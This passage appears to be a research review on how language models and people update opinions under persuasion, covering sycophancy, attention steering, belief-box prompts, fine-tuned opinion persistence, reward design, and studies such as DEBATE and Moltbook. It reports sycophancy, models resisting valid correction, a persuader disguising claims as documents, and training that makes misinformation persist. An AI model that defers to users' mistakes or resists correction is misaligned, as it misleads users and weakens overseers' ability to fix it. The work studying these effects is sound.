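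Training for both abilities together worked better, but it did not improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and test. Ma and colleagues partly explain this by showing that the neurons and attention heads (small units that move information between words) behind the two behaviours overlap substantially, so a change that weakens one tends to weaken the other. The reference notes in their tests always supported the right answer, so a model could do well by trusting anything labelled as a reference note, a danger the tests did not measure.

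Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found the same connection in current models. They measured how often a model switched to an answer the user proposed, and how often it switched to the same answer when the prompt attributed it to a trustworthy source such as an expert, textbook or search tool. For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the proposed answer was correct.

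| Model | Switched to the user's answer | Switched to the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would do better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also responded much less to a better source. Its rates of response to the user and to the source differed by 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Prompts that told models to defer less to the user, without mentioning other sources, lowered both rates. Across the four frontier models in the study, which included two versions of GPT-5.6, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

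These figures do not show that Opus 5 is the worse model. The sources gave no arguments, and anyone can claim that an expert agrees with them, so a model with good grounds for its answer may be right to give such a label little weight. The prompts are still good evidence of the trade-off, because they changed how readily the same model took advice from sources the prompts did not mention.

Shapira and colleagues searched two small open models for the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to agreement with users' mistakes, and set those weights to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. Their general abilities hardly changed. When the team repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when they repeated the original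 search with fresh examples, so agreeing with users' mistakes and accepting correct answers from reliable sources depend partly on the same weights.

Politeness alone seems unlikely to explain the models' behavior. Telling them that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference, and in the source results they often sided with a reliable source against the user.

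He, Xu and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), the model first reads the prompt and quotes the parts that contain user pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. When it then answers, the software reduces the attention that goes to the first and increases the attention that goes to the second. If the pressure holds a share *s* of the model's attention and the software multiplies its weight by $\alpha$, the new share is

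$$s'=\frac{\alpha s}{1-(1-\alpha)s}$$

With *s* = 0.3 and $\alpha$ = 0.2, the share falls from 30 to 8 per cent. In a test where a user pushed one answer and a supplied text supported another, this method made Qwen3.5 9B follow the user 5.5 per cent of the time, down from 22.5, and the text 58.2 per cent of the time, up from 44.0. Steering the same number of randomly chosen words achieved far less, so the benefit depends on the model's ability to tell pressure from information. A persuader could exploit this by presenting a claim as a document.

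### Belief boxes and stated open-mindedness

Prompts can also set an agent's stubbornness directly. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave agents a *belief box*, a list of statements in the prompt with a strength from 1 to 5 for each, and a level of open-mindedness from 1 to 5. After each round of debate, the agent rates its beliefs again. The researchers describe the intended behaviour as

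$$v'=v+\lambda a$$

where *v* is the old strength, *a* is the force of the argument and $\lambda$ is the agent's open-mindedness. The language model does not calculate this sum. It estimates the result from its reading of the debate.

The agents generally followed the instruction. On 46 disputed cases of professional ethics, Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o mini changed their minds more often as the stated open-mindedness rose, both towards the view that had won a debate on the case and away from it. This follows from the equation, in which $\lambda$ multiplies good and bad arguments alike, as the Belief Engine's uptake setting does. The prompt controls how easily an agent changes its mind without changing how it judges arguments.

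A belief box also affects how well an agent argues. An agent defended a view more successfully when its box contained that view at strength 5 than at strength 1. Instructing an agent to argue against a belief in its box made it less persuasive.

In another test, one agent faced up to four opponents. It started with the correct answer, or the winning view in the ethics cases, at strength 5. Every agent had the highest level of open-mindedness. The table shows how often the first agent changed sides over four rounds.

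| Model | Knowledge, 1 opponent | Knowledge, 3 | Ethics, 1 opponent | Ethics, 2 | Ethics, 3 | Ethics, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 18.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 9.1% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 31.3% | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Bilgin and colleagues conclude that larger groups have more influence, but only Phi-4's results on ethics clearly support this. On knowledge questions, three opponents changed the agent's mind less often than one did. The extra opponents ran on the same model and argued for the same answer, so they may have added little new. GPT-4o mini's firmness is surprising, because it gave in far more readily to peer pressure in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment. In that experiment, the prompt stated only the model's supposed earlier answer. A strong belief written into the prompt and repeated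 every round may be much harder to change.

### Making an assigned opinion last

For a simulation of people, the goal may be an agent that keeps whatever opinion the researcher gave it. Prompts often fail at this because the model drifts back to its own position. Brockers and colleagues measured that drift in conversations between two agents on 12 topics, from climate change to pizza and sushi. On their scale from −2 to 2, the expected change in agent *i*'s stance after talking to agent *j* is

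$$\alpha(x_j-x_i)+\beta_{\text{topic}}(b-x_i)+\beta_{\text{agree}}(2-x_i)+\beta_{\text{anchor}}(x_1(0)-x_i)$$

The four terms represent the influence of the other agent, the model's own lean towards a position *b*, a tendency to agree with any statement, and a pull towards the first speaker's opening stance. The last term applies only to the second speaker. All four usually fade within a few rounds.

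As in Probine and colleagues' equation, the model's own lean can move two agents that already agree. Considered alone, this lean explained more movement than any of the other three effects in all six models. The other agent's influence was comparable or larger only in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1, which also moved least overall. The tendency to agree was strong in Llama 3.1 8B and reversed in Qwen2.5 7B. The pull towards the opening stance predicted very little.

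The more widely an agent spread its probabilities over the possible answers, the more its next change in stance varied. The correlation ranged from 0.38 for Llama to 0.95 for Qwen. This uncertainty can identify agents that are easy to move, but it does not predict the direction of the change, so it cannot identify those about to make a mistake.

The team fine-tuned Mixtral on the climate messages to make assigned opinions last, training a separate copy on 725 messages for each level of agreement. Agents then settled much closer to their assigned opinions. Agents assigned strong disagreement were pulled towards the negative side of the scale only with this training. The fine-tuned agents also seemed to respond more to their partners, probably because the model's lean no longer worked against the assigned opinion, but this estimate is uncertain and comes from one topic.

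The messages for the lowest level included misinformation, and the training made that position persist too. That persistence suits a simulation of people who reject climate science, but it would be a serious fault in an assistant that gives advice.

### Choosing what to reward

Training a model to be both resistant and open requires a rule for which changes of answer are right, and existing studies use conflicting rules. He and colleagues count it as a success when a model adopts the answer in a supplied text that they deliberately made false, while Tan and colleagues count adopting a false answer as a failure. Each rule can be reasonable, since a person who asks what a document says wants the document's answer, but a model could improve on one test by getting worse on the other.

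Even when a question has a known answer, training can reward a model either for giving that answer or for responding well to the evidence it had. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a change is right depends on the support available at the time, regardless of the true answer. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of answer A over answer B, and a source that is right 80 per cent of the time says B. The odds for B are then (0.4/0.6) × (0.8/0.2), or 2.7 to 1, which makes B 73 per cent likely. The model should switch, although it will be wrong in 27 per cent of such cases, and training that rewards only correct answers would penalise it each time it was wrong. Over many examples these penalties do little harm, provided that the sources in training are right about as often as real ones.

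The mixture of true and false challenges therefore works as a hidden assumption about how often critics are right. The results for Holistic DPO on safety questions show how much depends on it. If those rates held elsewhere and every answer faced a challenge, the two trained versions of Llama would end with the following accuracy:

| Correct before the challenge | Resistance only | Holistic DPO |
|---|---|---|
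| 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 84% |

Above about 84 per cent accuracy, the stubborn model scores higher. Developers of a very accurate model could therefore raise its score by removing its ability to accept correction, if their test challenges answers regardless of whether they are right. But this would make the model worse for users who mostly object when they have found a real mistake.

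Compulsory voting has no answer key from which to build the pairs. If a developer labelled support for the policy as correct, DPO would teach the model to reject objections and accept supporting arguments, regardless of their quality. Similarly, safety training requires someone to decide which answers are safe, and if one of those decisions is wrong, a model trained to resist persuasion will also resist people who point out the error. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make models more stubborn and harder to control.

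Training could instead reward how a model updates. The voting agent should move further after a new objection than after a repeated one, and return towards its earlier stance when someone shows that a study was wrong. Two equally strong arguments on opposite sides should also move it equally far in log odds. The first two requirements can be applied without deciding whether compulsory voting is a good policy. The third requires someone to judge when a turnout study and an appeal to individual conscience are equally strong, and people who disagree about compulsory voting will often disagree about that too.

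## Evidence from human discussions and deployed agents

A simulated debate is a poor guide to a real one if the agents change their minds more readily than people do. To compare the two, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, recorded discussions among people and then had language models re-enact them. Their data cover 2,788 people in the United States, in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 contested statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified", in three stages:

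1. Each person privately rated their agreement on a six-point scale and explained the rating.
2. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of the group.
3. They privately rated the statement again.

Everyone in a group talked to each of the other three members once, so the researchers knew which messages each person had received. They then gave a model one person's demographic details, first rating, explanation and first post, and had it continue the discussion with three other simulated people. The table shows the average change in the standard deviation of opinions within a group. A negative number means the group's opinions moved closer together.

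| Opinions | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ratings | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| Public posts | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |

The simulated groups converged more than the human ones, especially in private. For public posts, the gap between people and Llama is smaller than either standard error (0.17 for people and 0.14 for Llama), so that comparison is weak evidence by itself, but two other small models showed the same pattern. A DeGroot model that the team fitted to the data converged even more on public posts, at −0.37.

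People and models both tended to move towards their first partner's stance, but Llama moved further than people did. One participant called major news organisations biased and held the strongest negative opinion throughout. The output simulating this participant included the phrase "a change of heart", and the simulated opinion ended at the opposite end of the scale.

Fine-tuning the model to predict what each person wrote next removed most of the excess convergence. It also taught the model to copy people's reluctance to change their minds, whether or not that reluctance was reasonable. This suits a simulation, but a model that resists evidence as often as people do may not be a good adviser.

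### Replaying people's opinions through the Belief Engine

Yang and colleagues used the same dataset to test how well the arguments people received explain their final opinions. They used the Belief Engine, which adds up arguments in log odds. For each of 2,495 participants, they started it at the person's first private rating, fed it the posts and messages the person had received, and compared its final stance with the person's. In this replay, anchoring multiplies the log odds of the starting opinion, and uptake sets the weight of each argument received.

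The table compares the engine's errors with those of two simpler forecasts. One assumes that nobody changes their mind, and the other adds the net evidence, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the starting stance. Stances are on a scale from −1 to 1, and the errors are root-mean-square, which gives large misses extra weight. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for each row using part of the data and measured the errors on the rest.

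| Participants | Number | No change | Net evidence | Belief Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.488 | 0.466 |
| Moved with the evidence | 542 | 0.718 | 0.689 | 0.395 |
| Moved against the evidence | 400 | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.006 |

The best settings differed sharply between groups. They had high uptake for people who moved with the evidence and almost none for those who moved against it. For people who did not move, they had almost no uptake and the strongest anchoring. A single setting for everyone, with low uptake and moderate anchoring, reduced the error by only 5 per cent compared with assuming no change.

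Even that small gain may not come entirely from the arguments. Weaker anchoring moves every starting stance towards neutral, which improves the forecast if people with extreme opinions tend to become more moderate. For example, someone who "probably agrees" starts at 0.64, and an anchoring of 0.5 lowers the forecast to 0.36 before the engine processes any arguments. Neither simpler forecast can make this adjustment. The adjustment probably also explains the improvement for people who moved against the evidence, because the engine had little else to adjust when there was almost no uptake.

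The three groups leave out 174 people. Yang and colleagues' averages imply that these people also changed their minds, by about 0.67 on average. Perhaps the evidence they received pointed in neither direction.

### Why these groups cannot be used for forecasting

Yang and colleagues used each person's final opinion to choose that person's group, which determined the settings. A forecaster would need to know the outcome first, so the much lower error for people who moved with the evidence does not mean that the engine can predict who will be persuaded.

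Suppose 100 people hear the same objections to compulsory voting. Afterwards, 25 have moved 0.6 towards the objections, 20 have moved 0.6 away from them, and 55 have not moved. If we sort people by these outcomes, we can give each group its own rule and reproduce all 100 final opinions exactly. But if we have to forecast the opinions beforehand, we can do no better than predict the average movement, 0.03 towards the objections, for everybody. The error is 0.401, compared with 0.402 for predicting no change.

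The problem remains when testing on held-out participants because the researchers sorted them by their final opinions too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups help to interpret changes but cannot be used to assign settings in advance. A forecast would need something measurable before the discussion, such as a person's confidence or how they had responded to arguments on another subject.

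More than half of the participants gave the same rating before and after the discussion. Among those who moved clearly with or against the evidence, 58 per cent moved with it, which is not far from the 50 per cent expected by chance. The software may have missed the arguments that mattered, or people may have responded to things it does not record, such as trust in the speaker. The discussions were also short online chats between strangers, and Yang and colleagues expect that people in a citizens' assembly, who arrive prepared to listen and compromise, might behave differently.

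### Judging single arguments

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite objections and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that earned a delta and one that didn't. Each model had to play the original poster and decide whether each reply had changed their view.

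The models disagreed with the real posters on 41 to 46 per cent of replies, while guessing would have produced 50 per cent disagreement. GPT-5.5 agreed with the posters most often, though only slightly more than the other models did. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so averaging several models would probably not correct the difference.

The models erred in different directions. Half of the replies had earned a delta, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 per cent of all replies and GLM-4.7 about 33 per cent. So although the simulated groups in DEBATE converged too much, not every model is too willing to agree.

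The models' judgements also depended on the role they played. When the researchers asked Gemini to act as an outside observer and predict the poster's reaction, its acceptance rate on the same replies fell from about 80 to 20 per cent. All eight models became more sceptical as observers. A researcher could therefore make a simulated population look gullible or stubborn just by changing the model's role.

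Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. Signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, influenced the models more than they influenced people. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42 per cent of the people who received them, but the models accepted only 24 per cent of these replies. This difference is based on about 60 examples, or 1 per cent of all replies.

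The finding that people reward novelty while models prefer familiar material needs careful interpretation, because the researchers measured novelty by how few words a reply shared with the original post. An objection the poster had already heard five times could still count as novel. The labels are also imperfect, because a poster who changed their mind later in the conversation counts as unpersuaded by the first reply.

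### Changes during a conversation

Most human studies measure opinions only before and after a discussion. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people, who rated their opinions from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. The researchers sorted 84 people's ratings into two clusters. By the end, the 44 people in one cluster had shifted less than a tenth as far as the 40 in the other, who moved a lot early on, then drifted partway back and levelled off.

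The sorting method always produces the number of clusters the researcher requests, so the clusters don't prove there are two kinds of people. But the large share who barely moved is consistent with DEBATE. The drift back is more surprising, since the persuader was still arguing. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's equation, a listener facing a persuader with a fixed stance moves steadily towards a limit without turning back. A listener who discounts repeated points while the early ones fade from memory could turn back, although the study did not test this explanation.

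Moore and colleagues found that language models with ordinary prompts did not reproduce these patterns. They built an alternative that keeps a network of related beliefs outside the model and updates it after each message. Another language model rated how human the resulting conversations looked, from 0 to 100. Real people's conversations scored 80, the belief network's 81 and an ordinary prompted model's 65. These ratings are weak evidence of human likeness, particularly since language models' judgments about which arguments persuade are closer to one another than to people's judgments.

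People and chatbots can also influence each other. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 people to consider everyday controversies. Some debated GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to start on the opposite side, while others only read an opposing statement. The table shows the average size of the change in opinion, in either direction, on a five-point scale.

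| Condition | People | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement only | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal information about the participant | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Debating either chatbot did not change people's opinions significantly more than reading the statement did. The chatbots' opinions changed more than the people's did. In 133 of the 166 conversations, the gap between the person's and the chatbot's opinions narrowed without the two swapping sides. The chatbot contributed more to the narrowing than the person did in 89 conversations and less in 36.

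The comparison exaggerates the difference between the chatbot and the people. The researchers assigned the chatbot's initial opinion, so some of its movement may have been a return to the model's prior. The two also started about 3.5 points apart out of a possible 4, which left the chatbot little room to move further from the person. The people's results include a comparison group, but the chatbot had no neutral conversation to show how far it would have drifted without an opponent.

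People may also be easier to persuade than these results suggest. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 percentage points further than a 200-word message did. That would be about 0.12 points on Jiang and colleagues' scale, which is roughly the difference they observed and too small for their experiment to detect reliably.

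People also respond to the amount of text in an argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with people, including champion debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive, and their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When restricted to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

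Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. People hardly noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. This partly resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that random text made a persuader's message more effective on language models. But the number of claims predicted how persuasive a message was to people better than the number of words did, so padding without claims would probably work less well on them.

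### How long persuasion lasts in people

In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained one month after participants talked to GPT-4o, depending on which of two conversations the researchers measured.

The 2026 study surveyed 2,782 people again on the same issues after 5 to 10 months. The table shows the effect on opinion compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

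| Persuader | Immediately | After 5–10 months | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The AI effect was still detectable, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points, but the human effect was not. The two shares are too uncertain to show that persuasion by AI fades more slowly. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give much more of a small bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable effect on a new donation. They had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

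Across the two studies, persuasion in people seems to fade quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. If it faded at a constant rate, with 39 per cent of the effect surviving each month, less than 1 per cent would remain after five months. The later study found 14 per cent, and even the lower end of its interval corresponds to about 3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the studies used different AI models and issues.

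The studies also measured the effect of a single conversation, or of a few conversations on different issues. Someone who talks to a chatbot every week might retain more, or might stop responding to arguments they have heard before. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

### Human forgetting and loss of context

These percentages cannot be converted into a forgetting factor for an agent, because the follow-ups measured the combined effect of different processes. Over months, a person's memories fade and change, while new conversations, news and experiences move their opinions in other directions.

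A language model with fixed weights doesn't forget as time passes. If the voting agent's software reopens a saved conversation after ten months, the model reads the same text as on the day it ended. Deleting the conversation removes its effect at once, unless the agent has saved notes. Jeong and colleagues found that a stance can also fade within a conversation. That fading depends on what the model reads in the meantime, not on how much time passes.

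Averages can hide this difference. Suppose a persuader changes the minds of 100 agents, and the software then saves notes for 14 of them and deletes everything for the rest. If the notes fully preserve the new stance, the group retains 14 per cent of the effect, the same share as the people in the 2026 study, but no agent's opinion has partly faded. Restoring the deleted conversations would also bring back the full effect in the other 86 agents, which no one can do with a person's memory.

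### Agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social platform on which language-model agents write all the posts and comments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studies how agents' posts changed over time, when the platform had more than two million registered agents. It embeds each post and compares the embeddings from day to day. The average content soon stabilised, but individual posts remained varied. Agents' posts hardly responded to upvotes or to the agents they interacted with, and no agent stayed influential for long.

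This seems to conflict with *MoltNet* (2026), which covers 148,000 Moltbook agents over one month. It reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and that their posts then drifted away from their declared personas. Both results can hold, because an agent can post more and drift from its persona without moving towards the views of its audience or anyone else.

Agents of the same kind might converge too much in the laboratory yet barely influence one another on Moltbook. In DEBATE, each agent had to answer a partner directly, with the previous discussion in its context. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) traces patterns on Moltbook to how OpenClaw, the software behind most Moltbook agents, assembles the text they read. If the software leaves an argument out of an agent's context, that argument cannot affect the agent's next post, even if the underlying model is easy to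 persuade.

None of these studies measures beliefs. Embeddings mainly record what a post is about, so opposite claims such as "compulsory voting works" and "compulsory voting does not work" may have similar embeddings. An agent that switches from posting about voting to posting about gardening shows a large change in its embeddings, although its stance on voting may not have changed.

Two other comparisons with human discussions have the same limitation, because the tone and subject of comments don't show whether a reader changed its mind. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) finds that Moltbook comments are about twice as long as human ones and often turn general subjects into discussions of AI identity. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) finds that negative posts attract more comments.

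Two short searches of recent preprints found no study that followed Moltbook agents' stances on a fixed proposition. To fill that gap, researchers would need to question the same agents privately and repeatedly, and record which posts each agent read between rounds. They would also need to question the agents with and without the current feed in context, to check whether a changed stance persists without it.
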